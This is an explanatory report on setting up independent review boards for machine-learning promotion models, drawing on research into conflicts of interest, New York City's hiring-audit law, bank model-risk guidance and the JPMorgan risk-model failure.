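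Review boards vary in size. A British panel that advises the police-technology company Axon has 7 members, while Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, has 22. Larger boards can take on more cases and include more kinds of people, but smaller ones can agree more easily. A conflict of interest also does more damage on a small board, because one compromised member has 20% of the votes on a board of five, about 14% on a board of seven and 5% on a board of 20.

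Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need ethical expertise as well as technical and legal knowledge. The IDA list has no ethicist, although most of the paper is about ethics. For a promotion model, an ethicist who advises without a vote would probably be enough. Every member should have to consider how many officers the service may wrongly exclude, and a permanent ethicist might give the others an excuse to leave that question to the ethicist.

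Schuett and colleagues note that management may take senior board members more seriously, but that junior people often do the actual work. A captain may also hesitate to contradict a colonel, so the most junior members should speak and vote first.

Most members of a military board would already have a salary, but the outsider would need a fee. Schuett and colleagues consider unpaid service reasonable only when the work is part-time or light. Axon paid the members of an earlier ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which came to $15,000 for two official meetings a year, plus travel. Members of Meta's board reportedly receive six-figure salaries. The outsider's fee would probably need to be larger than Axon's, because testing a promotion model takes longer than two meetings.

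### A board with seven seats

For the captains' promotion score, a board of three permanent members and four added ones could look like this:

| Seat | Member | Reason for the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Machine-learning specialist who did not work on the model | Reruns the code and finds faults such as the late evaluations |
| Permanent | Statistician of personnel testing | Judges whether the scores predict performance and whether the service measures performance well |
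| Permanent | Lawyer who does not advise the personnel command | Checks what a promotion board may see and whether a proposed correction is legal |
| Added | Former member of a promotion board for majors | Knows why past boards chose as they did and how members would use a score |
| Added | Captain elected by other captains | Knows how raters currently write evaluations, and gives the people scored a vote |
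| Added | More senior officer from a branch with unusual evaluations, such as military intelligence | Can recognise good files that the model may misjudge, and no longer competes for this promotion |
| Added | Outsider with no job, contract or close relative in the service | Questions what insiders take for granted, and has no career in the service to protect |

Approving a new model would require four of the board's seven votes, including at least three from the added members. The three permanent specialists couldn't approve a model on their own, and the elected captain could neither approve nor block one alone.

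At least five members should be present for a decision, including the captain and the outsider. Either of those two could then block a decision by staying away, so the board should be able to go ahead without a member who misses a meeting after proper notice. Germany's Works Constitution Act has a similar rule for conciliation committees when one side fails to attend. The developer and the personnel command would answer questions but have no seat.

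A company could use the same structure but replace the former promotion board member with an experienced manager from another division, and the captain with an employee elected by the staff. A company that can fill only five seats might appoint one person who knows both machine learning and personnel testing, and drop the seat for the more senior officer. It should keep the elected employee and the outsider, because technical advice is easier to buy than either of their perspectives.

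## What counts as a conflict of interest, and which remedies work?

Almost everyone who understands a personnel model well has a stake in it. For the captains' promotion score, this applies to at least five parties. The developer's reputation depends on the score working. The software vendor wants the service to renew its contract. The office that runs the promotion boards saves weeks of reading. A retired colonel sat on the boards whose decisions trained the model, and a serving captain will soon receive a score. Giving all five a vote would make a review board hard to trust, but the board would know very little about the model if it never heard from any of them.

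A vested interest becomes a conflict of interest when it is strong enough that it could sway a reviewer's judgment, even if nobody proves that it did. Under US securities rules published on GovInfo, company auditors must be independent "in fact and in appearance". Appearances matter in promotions too, because a captain passed over for promotion can't watch the review board at work and may have little besides its members' names to judge it by.

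Gelder and colleagues would exclude or limit members with a "significant" vested interest, so a board needs a way to tell which interests are significant. A workable test is to ask what would change for the member personally if the board rejected the model. The developer would lose two years' work, but a lawyer from another command would be unaffected. The test has to cover workload and reputation as well as money, because an ordinary financial disclosure form would probably identify only the vendor's employee among the five members.

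Holding an opinion, such as doubting that software can judge officers, does not by itself give a professor a vested interest. But a professor who has built a career on those doubts may find it awkward to approve a model.

### What each remedy costs

Exclusion keeps a person with a conflict off the board altogether. It is the surest remedy, but it also deprives the board of the most expertise. If only six people in a service understand models of evaluation text and four of them worked on the model under review, exclusion leaves two candidates.

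A non-voting seat lets the board use the knowledge of someone who has a conflict of interest. That person can answer questions and correct mistakes, but can also steer the discussion, and colleagues may hesitate to criticise a model in front of the person who built it. The board can reduce both problems by asking non-voting members to leave before it deliberates.

Recusal removes a member from one matter and suits occasional conflicts, such as that of a statistician who once advised one of several vendors. It is useless for a developer on a board that reviews only that developer's model.

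Withdrawal also changes the voting. On the seven-seat board proposed earlier, approval of a new model needs four votes, including three from the four added members. If the captain withdraws and nobody takes the seat, the other three added members must all agree, so each of them gains a veto. The board therefore needs substitutes chosen before a dispute arises.

Disclosure means that a member tells colleagues about an interest and continues to participate in the review. It takes almost no effort, and the board loses no experts. But it works only if the colleagues know how much to discount the member's opinion, and they usually have no way to work that out.

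Rotation, which limits how long anyone serves, helps with interests that grow over time, such as friendships with users or a wish to defend earlier approvals. The law against serving on successive promotion boards has a similar effect. Rotation does not address a stake that a member has from the first day. For example, replacing a vendor's employee with another from the same company would not remove the conflict.

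Rotating members does not resolve every conflict of interest. According to the Department of Defense's *DACODAI in the Armed Forces Report to Congress* (2023), members of a former Pentagon advisory committee on diversity and inclusion could serve no more than two consecutive terms without special approval, and had to deliberate free from conflicts of interest. The committee's chair, a retired general, also chaired the board of KBR, a large defence contractor. That job would have had no bearing on most of the committee's work. But if the committee had been asked to assess KBR software, the chair would have needed to withdraw, because a term limit would not have removed the conflict.

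The last remedy is to change who appoints and pays the reviewers. It addresses the reviewer's interest in being invited back, which the other remedies tend to leave unaddressed. A consultant who owns no shares in the vendor may still know that clients rarely rehire someone who rejects their products. Paying reviewers from a separate budget removes much of that pressure. However, an outside body must then find the money and know enough to choose competent people, and it may have interests of its own.

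### The five people, one by one

The developer should have no seat on the board. A developer's stake covers the whole model and won't fade during the review, so recusal and rotation would achieve nothing. The board should still question the developer at length and ask for written answers that other specialists can check. The same applies to anyone who designed the developer's tests. Schulker and colleagues, for example, describe how RAND researchers built promotion models for the Air Force and wrote guidance on testing such models. Those researchers would be excellent witnesses but should not vote on their own system.

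A rival developer has the opposite stake, so it has a strong incentive to look for faults in the model. The board could invite a rival to challenge the model, but rivals should not vote on it either.

The vendor's employee should also be excluded, as should anyone who owns shares in the company or advises it for a fee. The prospect of a future job is a conflict that is easier to overlook. A colonel who retires six months after the vote could go to work for the vendor, and might have been considering that during the review. A promise not to work for the vendor for two years afterwards would reduce the temptation, but might also deter some good candidates.

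The personnel office is a harder case because its interest overlaps with the service's. If the captains' score cuts a ten-member board's work from six weeks to three, it frees 30 weeks of senior officers' time a year. The review board should count that in the model's favour, but the officers whose time is freed should not decide how much it is worth.

The office could send someone without a vote to explain deadlines and procedures. Before anyone sees the test results, it should also estimate the time saved, so that bad results don't lead it to raise the estimate. For a voting member who knows promotions, the service can appoint someone who used to run the boards and now works elsewhere.

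The retired colonel's conflict concerns reputation. If the reviewers find that the model marks down officers whose raters write vaguely, past promotion boards probably did the same. The colonel might resist that conclusion, or might resent the software for replacing people like him and look for reasons to reject it.

The colonel's conflict of interest is more serious the more of the training files he helped to judge. If he helped to judge only 400 of 20,000 files, or 2%, he could disclose the connection, vote on most matters, and withdraw when the board considers whether the old decisions were fair. A better solution is to seat someone who served on promotion boards in years outside the training data. The colonel could then appear as a witness and explain oddities in the decisions he remembers.

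Everyone already knows that the captain has a stake, so disclosing it adds nothing. Whether she stands to gain or lose is less obvious. A captain who knows that the new version gives her a 92 has a strong reason to approve it, but without seeing her score she mainly knows how the model affects her branch. The service should therefore withhold members' own scores until after the vote. If a proposed change clearly helps or hurts her branch, she should let an elected substitute from another branch take her place.

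### Money and votes on drug committees

The best-known evidence on financial ties comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) compared how members with and without reported ties to drug companies voted, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

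Compared with members who had no ties, members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for a drug, those odds correspond to chances of about 60% and 83%. On a seven-member board where the other six each have a 50% chance of voting for approval and everyone votes independently, one member at 83% would raise the chance of a majority for approval from 50% to about 60%. The real effect could be larger, since that member can also persuade the others.

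The study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may recruit advisers who already like their drugs. This makes little practical difference for a review board, since a member who favours the vendor for either reason is a poor judge of its product.

The finding carries over fairly well to vendors. An expert who advises several competing vendors may be a safer choice than one who advises only the vendor under review. But a service with a single model built in-house has no competing vendors to balance an expert's ties, so nearly every connection to that model is of the more worrying kind. The study also does not cover people who want to save time or protect their reputation.

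The FDA's committees include representatives of patients and consumers as well as scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to these members' conflicts. Some are active in advocacy groups that take money from drug companies. An employee representative on a review board could have a similar indirect tie through, for instance, a professional association that the vendor sponsors. The board should ask elected members the same questions about conflicts that it asks the specialists.

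### Do people with conflicts step aside?

Recusal depends on members admitting they have a conflict. *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (Campbell, Weissman and colleagues, 2006) surveyed members of research ethics boards at 100 academic institutions, and 574 replied, a response rate of 67%.

Of those who replied, 36% had at least one tie to industry in the previous year. About 15% said their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had a tie with, or by its competitor. Of this group, 58% said they always told a board official about the tie, and 23% said they never did. Roughly 65% said they never voted on such studies, and 19% said they always did.

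The true figures may be worse, since members who hide a conflict from their board might also hide it in a survey. When Campbell's team repeated the survey in 2014, industry ties were about as common as before, but members with conflicts were more likely to disclose them. This suggests that disclosure can improve, but the surveys don't show whether the boards' decisions improved too.

Undisclosed conflicts would probably be a bigger problem for personnel models. A consulting fee leaves a payment record, but no record shows that a member's best friend built the model or that the member's office would save three weeks. Before each review, the chair should ask every member specific questions instead of waiting for them to volunteer conflicts, such as whether their own office would have more or less work if the board rejected the model.

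### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only from a distance. Advisers saw the jars up close and suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers when the volunteer's estimate was accurate and others when it was too high.

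Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers didn't know about the incentive. When the advisers had to disclose it, they suggested about $24. The volunteers discounted the advice, but too little, and their estimates rose from about $17 to about $18. Some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and others may have felt that disclosing the incentive entitled them to exaggerate.

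Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private.

These were brief encounters over small sums, and reviewers who will work together for years have more reason to be honest. They can also check a colleague's claims, whereas the volunteers could not open the jars. If a member with a tie to the vendor says the error rate is 2%, another member can rerun the test.

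The pressure to comply could easily be stronger on a military board. If a colonel announces that he has advised the vendor and then recommends approval, a captain who disagrees seems to be questioning the colonel's honour. This is another reason for members to record their own conclusions first, and a reason to vote in private. Disclosure is weak protection by itself and is most useful when it leads to recusal or an extra test.

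### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

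The old system was corrupt despite several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team had to renew its certificate every two years, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which for most of them was less than the cost of taking the measurements honestly. Some auditors had apparently not taken all the readings they reported.

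The researchers chose half of the plants at random for a new arrangement with four parts, each of which has a rough equivalent for personnel models:

| Gujarat | Equivalent for a personnel model |
|---|---|
| The plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor | A body outside the personnel command draws reviewers from a qualified pool |
| A central fund paid a flat fee that covered the cost of the work | The reviewers receive the same adequate fee whether they approve or reject the model |
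| A technical agency made surprise visits to repeat some measurements, with a 20% chance for each reading | A separate team reruns a random fifth of the reviewers' tests |
| In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy | Part of the fee depends on whether the reruns give the same results |

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

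Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and still found more truthful reports under the new arrangement. This suggests that the terms of the job can change how the same people behave, so changing who pays a review board's members may achieve more than looking for reviewers of good character.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so the effect of random assignment or central payment alone is unknown. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. The experiment also didn't test rotation. It shows only that a great deal of false reporting remained under a three-year limit when plants still hired and paid the auditors.

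The results should apply to parts of a review that a second team can repeat, such as error rates for each branch. They are much less informative about judgments, such as how many captains a service may wrongly exclude to save time. Paying reviewers to agree with another team on such questions could reward them for guessing what the other team would say.

Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, so truthful reports had consequences, while a personnel command might ignore a critical review. Random assignment needs enough work to support a pool of auditors. A single service with two models can't easily maintain a pool, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and several civilian agencies could share one.

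### New York City's definition of an independent auditor

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest legal model because it covers promotion as well as hiring. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or employees in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the people the tool assesses.

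The Rules of the City of New York require an independent auditor to be able to exercise objective and impartial judgment. They disqualify anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who works for the employer during the audit. After public comments on its first draft, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022) clarified that the vendor's employees and anyone with a financial interest in the vendor or the employer are also disqualified.

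These rules would disqualify at least four of the five people around the captains' score. One helped build the score, one works for the vendor, and two, the personnel officer and the captain, work for the employer. The retired colonel might pass, because he no longer works for the service and it is doubtful that judging files years ago counts as developing a tool that was later trained on them.

The rules are weaker on who pays the auditor. The final rules don't allow vendors to conduct the audits themselves, although Fortune (2021) had reported that they would. But in the city's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor gives the data to an independent auditor. The auditor's fee evidently doesn't count as a disqualifying financial interest, and the arrangement is close to the one that failed in Gujarat. If an auditor has ten clients who each pay $20,000 a year, offending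 one could cost the firm a tenth of its income.

The ban on employment also applies only during the audit. An auditor could join the vendor a month after approving its product without breaking this rule.

The audit only compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 30, or 0.80. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained to Fortune that the law left out age and disability. The calculation also doesn't show whether the tool predicts performance.

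The Rules of the City of New York let an employer rely on an audit of other employers' data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects 50 of the men at each. It selects 48 women at each of nine employers, but only 30 at the tenth. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 0.60, but the combined ratio is a reassuring 0.92.

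City guidance doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But ignoring one has become riskier since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to recognise claims based on discriminatory effects, even where nobody intended to discriminate.

Compliance seems to be poor, although the exact rate is unknown. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may have broken no law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The employer makes the initial judgment about whether its tool is covered. A promotion board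 that treated a score as one factor among many would probably fall outside the law.

The state comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found more direct evidence of flaws in the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, DLA Piper reports. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

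The city's officials had no obvious financial reason to overlook those problems, but according to the comptroller, they had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Independence did little good without the right procedures and expertise.

The law has been in effect since July 2023, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), dated 20 November, lists New York City among the places with current protections. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but neither step changes who hires the auditor.

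### Reviews that vendors arrange for themselves

Some vendors arranged outside scrutiny before any law required it. Three well-known sellers of hiring software did so in quite different ways:

| Vendor | Reviewers | Who paid | Who set the scope | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | Computer scientists at Northeastern University | pymetrics, through a grant to the university | The researchers and the company together | A research paper with the method and results |
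| HireVue | ORCAA, an algorithm-auditing firm | HireVue | HireVue and the firm | A company announcement, with conditions on access to the report |
| HiredScore | A board of six professors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The members' names and a general mission |

The pymetrics review is the most useful to an outsider. The company sold games that score job applicants and claimed to test its models for gaps between groups before clients used them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined the source code and data and found that the company broadly did what it claimed. Pymetrics paid for the review through a university grant, which gave the researchers some protection if the company was dissatisfied.

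Some of the paper's authors worked for pymetrics, though, and the audit didn't test whether the games measure anything that matters in a job. A vendor that helps set an audit's scope can choose questions on which it expects to do well, without interfering with the results. A review board considering such a product could accept the paper as evidence on group differences but would still have to test whether the scores predict job performance.

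HireVue's audit, announced in January 2021, covered one use of its assessments, for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued that the company's announcement claimed more than the audit supported. Few readers could check his claim for themselves, because HireVue controlled access to the report. A board buying from any vendor should ask for the full report and permission to discuss it with the auditor in private.

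HiredScore has an advisory board rather than an audit. The board's six professors work at Wharton, Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania, and their fields include labour economics and ethical algorithms. The company says they share insights and give strategic advice and feedback. It doesn't mention any access to its code, right to publish criticism or power over its products. Customers can't tell whether the professors give blunt and valuable advice in private.

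These professors' names should reassure a buyer much less than a published test would. An employer forming a review board for HiredScore's software should also leave them off it, because serving on only one company's advisory board was the kind of tie associated with the strongest bias in the drug committees' votes.

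## What makes a board independent of the model's users?

A review board can exclude everyone with a conflict of interest and still depend on the people whose model it reviews. Suppose none of the seven members of the captains' review board gains anything from the promotion score. The general who runs the personnel command may still pay for the board's analysts, his staff may decide which records the reviewers see, and his command may choose where the officers on the board serve next. The members would then have good reasons to avoid annoying him.

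### Effective challenge in US banks

Banks rely on models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose, and their regulators have long worried about who checks those models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often called SR 11-7. It introduced many banks to the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to change it.

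Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and a reviewer can have two without the third. A statistician who works for the developer may understand a promotion score well but have little incentive to criticise it. An outside professor may have the incentive and the competence, but no influence if nobody at the personnel command has to read her report.

The Federal Reserve and OCC didn't want banks to leave the job of reviewing a model to its users. Users know the work and will complain when a model hurts their results, but they are less likely to question one that helps them. They may decide that a model is safe because they like its output. A personnel command would notice at once if its scoring software crashed a week before a promotion board met, but it could easily miss 30 wrongly excluded officers because the list would still arrive on time.

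The regulators wanted reviewers who generally had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. They also thought banks should judge independence by actions and outcomes, such as the problems reviewers found and what managers did about them. A personnel review board could publish a list of the changes its reviews have led to. If it has examined 12 models in four years and changed none of them, the models may have been well built, but someone should check whether the reviews are thorough.

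On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued jointly with it. Effective challenge survives, and reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Much of the detail around it is looser:

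| Question | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a review good? | Critical review by people with the right incentives, competence and influence | Rigour and effectiveness, more than the bank's organisational structure |
| How often should a bank review a model? | At least once a year | It depends on the model and how it changes |
| Can a bank use a model before validation? | Yes, if validation isn't feasible, with other controls and a written explanation | Yes, for reasons such as an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
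| Which banks is it for? | Banks of all sizes, with simpler methods for small ones | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

Regulators will not criticize banks merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices. They also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

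The regulators have a point about structure, since a separate reporting line doesn't ensure that a board finds errors. But outsiders can check a reporting line much more easily than they can check how rigorous the board's reviews are.

The exception for urgent needs would also be risky in personnel work, because a command that routinely starts late would always have an urgent need. An employer writing rules for a promotion score would do better to start from the 2011 version.

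Either version would need additions for newer software, because the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, so the part of the Army's pilot for sergeants that checks whether a soldier has attended the right school would probably not count as a model, but the part that scores evaluations probably would.

### How JPMorgan approved a faulty risk model

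JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty risk model for its Chief Investment Office less than ten months after SR 11-7 came out. The office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. By January 2012, the office held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts.

JPMorgan limited the portfolio's value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most it would lose on an ordinary day. The bank calculated VaR at the 95% level, so losses should exceed the estimate on about one day in 20. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) describes how the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits that month.

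The office's own staff had developed a new VaR model that showed much less risk. The office pressed the bank's Model Review Group to approve the model by the end of January, and the group did. The portfolio's reported VaR immediately fell by about half, which ended the breach and left room for more trading.

The Model Review Group was separate from the traders, but JPMorgan's management task force later found that pressure from the traders may have made the group hurry and become more willing to overlook problems. The group knew that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand. It accepted plans to automate this, but the traders' office never carried them out. The group also required only limited testing against past results.

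One spreadsheet mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would have given about 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of about 9.5% (10 divided by 105). Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halved every change and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. A reviewer could probably have found it by checking one day's figures with a calculator.

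On May 10, 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to a 2013 order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. In the accompanying quarterly report, management described the bank's disclosure controls as effective. JPMorgan went back from its new model to the old one, and the losses eventually exceeded $6 billion. In January 2013 the bank entered into consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It told investors that many of the required changes matched its own investigators' recommendations.

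The model was only one cause of the loss. The traders chose the positions, and Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in four months. But approving the model stopped one of the warnings just before the traders took bigger risks.

The bank's own report on the affair should be read with some caution. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called it an "inside job" and noted that the task force's views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched what he had already concluded about himself. The report's admissions about the Model Review Group are more credible because they embarrassed the bank and Senate investigators reached similar conclusions.

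Reviewers outside the bank can also fail to review a model properly. Senate investigators criticised the OCC, the bank's regulator, for failing to question a new model that had dramatically lowered the reported risk.

### What carries over to a personnel command

A personnel command that builds, uses and checks its own model has less protection than JPMorgan had, since the bank had a separate review group. For AutoCSL, the Army's algorithm for command assessment invitations, the team that built it also judged the cases where its results differed from those of human readers. A personnel command also faces a temptation similar to that of JPMorgan's traders, who wanted a lower risk figure, because it wants fewer files to read.

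The biggest difference is how the fault comes to light. JPMorgan's losses exposed its problem within about four months, but a bad promotion score costs the command no money, so there is no such loss to expose it. A personnel model therefore probably depends on its reviewers more than the bank's experience suggests.

A review board could take two simple steps to guard against what went wrong at JPMorgan. It should record every request to speed up a review and who made it. If it approves a model because of a promised repair, the approval should expire on a fixed date unless the reviewers have seen the repair by then.

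The board should also run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with what happened, as the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011. If the new version of a retention model predicts half as many departures as the old one, the developer should have to explain the difference before anyone uses the lower number. The lower number may be right, for instance if the service has just raised pay.

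### Reporting line, appointment and removal

The board should report to someone who has authority over the personnel command but gains little from the model. For an Army promotion score, that could be the office of the civilian secretary, who already appoints promotion boards. If the board reports to the general who runs the command, he can decide how much of its criticism anyone else hears. Accreditation of military models has a similar weakness because the sponsor makes the final decision. A federal agency that adopts the independent review in the White House's AI guidance would also have to decide whom its reviewers report to.

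The secretary may also have a stake, especially after promising Congress that the software will save money. In that case, the board should send a copy of its report to a second office, such as the service's inspector general. In a company, the audit committee of the board of directors is the natural recipient, because the head of human resources often commissioned the model.

Whoever receives the board's reports should also appoint its members. The personnel command could object to a candidate in writing, since it may know about a conflict that nobody else does, but it should not propose candidates or choose replacements. The appointing office should also decide whether to remove a member. Otherwise the command could respond to a critical report by finding a reason to remove its author.

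Army Human Resources Command builds promotion software and also manages officers' careers, so an officer on a review board who criticises the software may need the command's help to get a good next post. The Army could fill the board's permanent seats with civilians, or have the secretary's office approve the next assignment of any officer who serves on it. Officers about to retire have less to fear from the command, but they may be looking for work with a vendor.

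### Money and staff time

A model's users can delay or prevent a test without forbidding it if the review board depends on them for analysts. Suppose a board needs 600 hours of analysts' time to examine a retrained model, and the personnel command lends it four analysts for ten hours a week each. The work should take 15 weeks. If the command takes two analysts back after five weeks for an urgent project, the remaining 400 hours will take 20 weeks instead of ten, and the whole review will take 25 weeks.

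In the yearly calendar described earlier, the reviewers had 26 weeks between the end of retraining and the announcement of the promotion board. Running all the tests would leave one week for them to write their report and for the developer to fix any problems they had found, so they would probably drop some tests.

A board needs its own analysts and a budget that someone outside the command sets at least a year ahead. The budget should be a fixed annual sum, because charging each project a review fee, though simple, would give the board a reason to want more models. It should also include some spare hours, because the most important tests are often follow-ups to a strange result.

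The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested linking model validators' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their work and how critical and unbiased it is. A good evaluation matters more to officers than a bonus, so someone outside the personnel command should write the evaluations of officers who serve on the board. The evaluator could check whether another analyst can reproduce a member's tests. Crediting members for the number of models they approve or reject would push their votes in one direction.

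### Protection from reprisal

US law forbids superiors to reprimand or coerce members of an officer promotion board over their recommendations. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is closer to what reviewers of algorithms need. It covers work found through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps, where software may assign jobs, monitor workers and suspend their accounts.

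The directive requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, with the training and authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these staff for doing this job.

Reviewers need independence from the model's users because a manager who relies on the model may object when they overrule it. Suppose software recommends action against 200 couriers for late deliveries, and an employee overrules it in 60 cases because the police had closed a bridge. If her manager's target is to deal with late couriers quickly, he may see her as the problem. The same could happen to a career manager who keeps putting rejected officers back on a list.

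The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual automated decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in the future, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

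Two years between evaluations is too long for a promotion score that a service retrains annually, because a faulty version could be introduced and replaced before anyone evaluates it. The directive also leaves the platform in charge of evaluating itself, so it protects the individual overseer better than the evaluation.

Member states have until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, staff there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The directive applies only to platform work, so it doesn't cover an ordinary employer's promotion model.

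If a service copied the protection, a reviewer who got a bad posting could still rarely prove that her vote was the reason, and the command could always cite the needs of the service. A safer rule would require the command to justify to the secretary's office any dismissal, unwanted transfer or sharply worse evaluation of a member in the two years after she leaves the board. This would still miss subtle retaliation, such as a lukewarm word to a future boss.

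### Access, and the tests a board should be able to run

Reviewers who can't examine the model will learn only what its users choose to tell them, even if the reviewers have secure jobs and a good budget. Officials can mislead a board without lying, for example by reporting the error rate for all officers and leaving out the figures for each branch. Secrecy can similarly prevent the people scored from checking their ratings, as it did for teachers in Houston.

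A board with the access that Gelder and colleagues recommend could run these tests:

| Test | What the reviewers do | What they need | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Score last year's files again with the same version | Code, settings, data and a place to run them | Manual steps or undocumented changes that alter the scores |
| Known cases | Score a fixed set of files on which experts agree | A way to submit files | A retrained version that fails on easy cases |
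| Small changes | Replace one phrase in an evaluation with a close synonym | A way to submit files | Scores that jump because of a rater's style |
| Branch and group | Calculate errors separately for each branch, sex and race | Personal data that the developer may have kept out of the model | Faults that a good average hides |
| Earlier years | Train the model on records up to different dates, then score the same officers with each version | Training code and old records | Predictions that depend heavily on the period |
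| Back-test | Compare forecasts with results from a later period | Results that the developer didn't use | A model that fits the past but predicts badly |
| Second model | Score the same files with a different model | Data, and time to build or buy the other model | Officers whom the models rank very differently |
| Overrides | Track people whom staff added to or removed from the model's list | A record of each change and its result | Errors that staff correct regularly |

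Testing the model with known cases and small changes works even when a vendor won't reveal its code. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still wants banks to understand and validate the models they buy. An employer should write the board's access into the contract, because it will have little bargaining power once the promotion office relies on the product.

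The board should run its tests on computers that belong to someone other than the model's users. Whoever manages the computers can see which tests the reviewers run and may be able to delay them. A separate system costs more and needs strong security, since the records include evaluations and personal details of thousands of people.

Reviewers should check the records before they check the model. Gelder and colleagues point out that people tend to notice when their pay is too low, so pay data get corrected. Staff may enter other information in a hurry and never look at it again. Reviewers should be most suspicious of fields that nobody had a reason to correct until the model started using them.

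#### Testing whether words stand in for a branch

Calculating error rates by branch can show that a model treats intelligence officers worse, but not why. Gelder and colleagues describe a method developed at IDA that could help. The analyst includes each officer's group when training the model, then averages the predictions as if every officer were a mixture of all the groups.

Suppose two branches are the same size, and the phrase "decisive leader" appears in 60% of infantry files but only 10% of intelligence files. Past boards selected 70% of infantry officers whose files contained the phrase and 65% of those whose files did not. For intelligence officers, the figures were 55% and 50%. In both branches, the selection rate was five percentage points higher for officers whose files contained the phrase.

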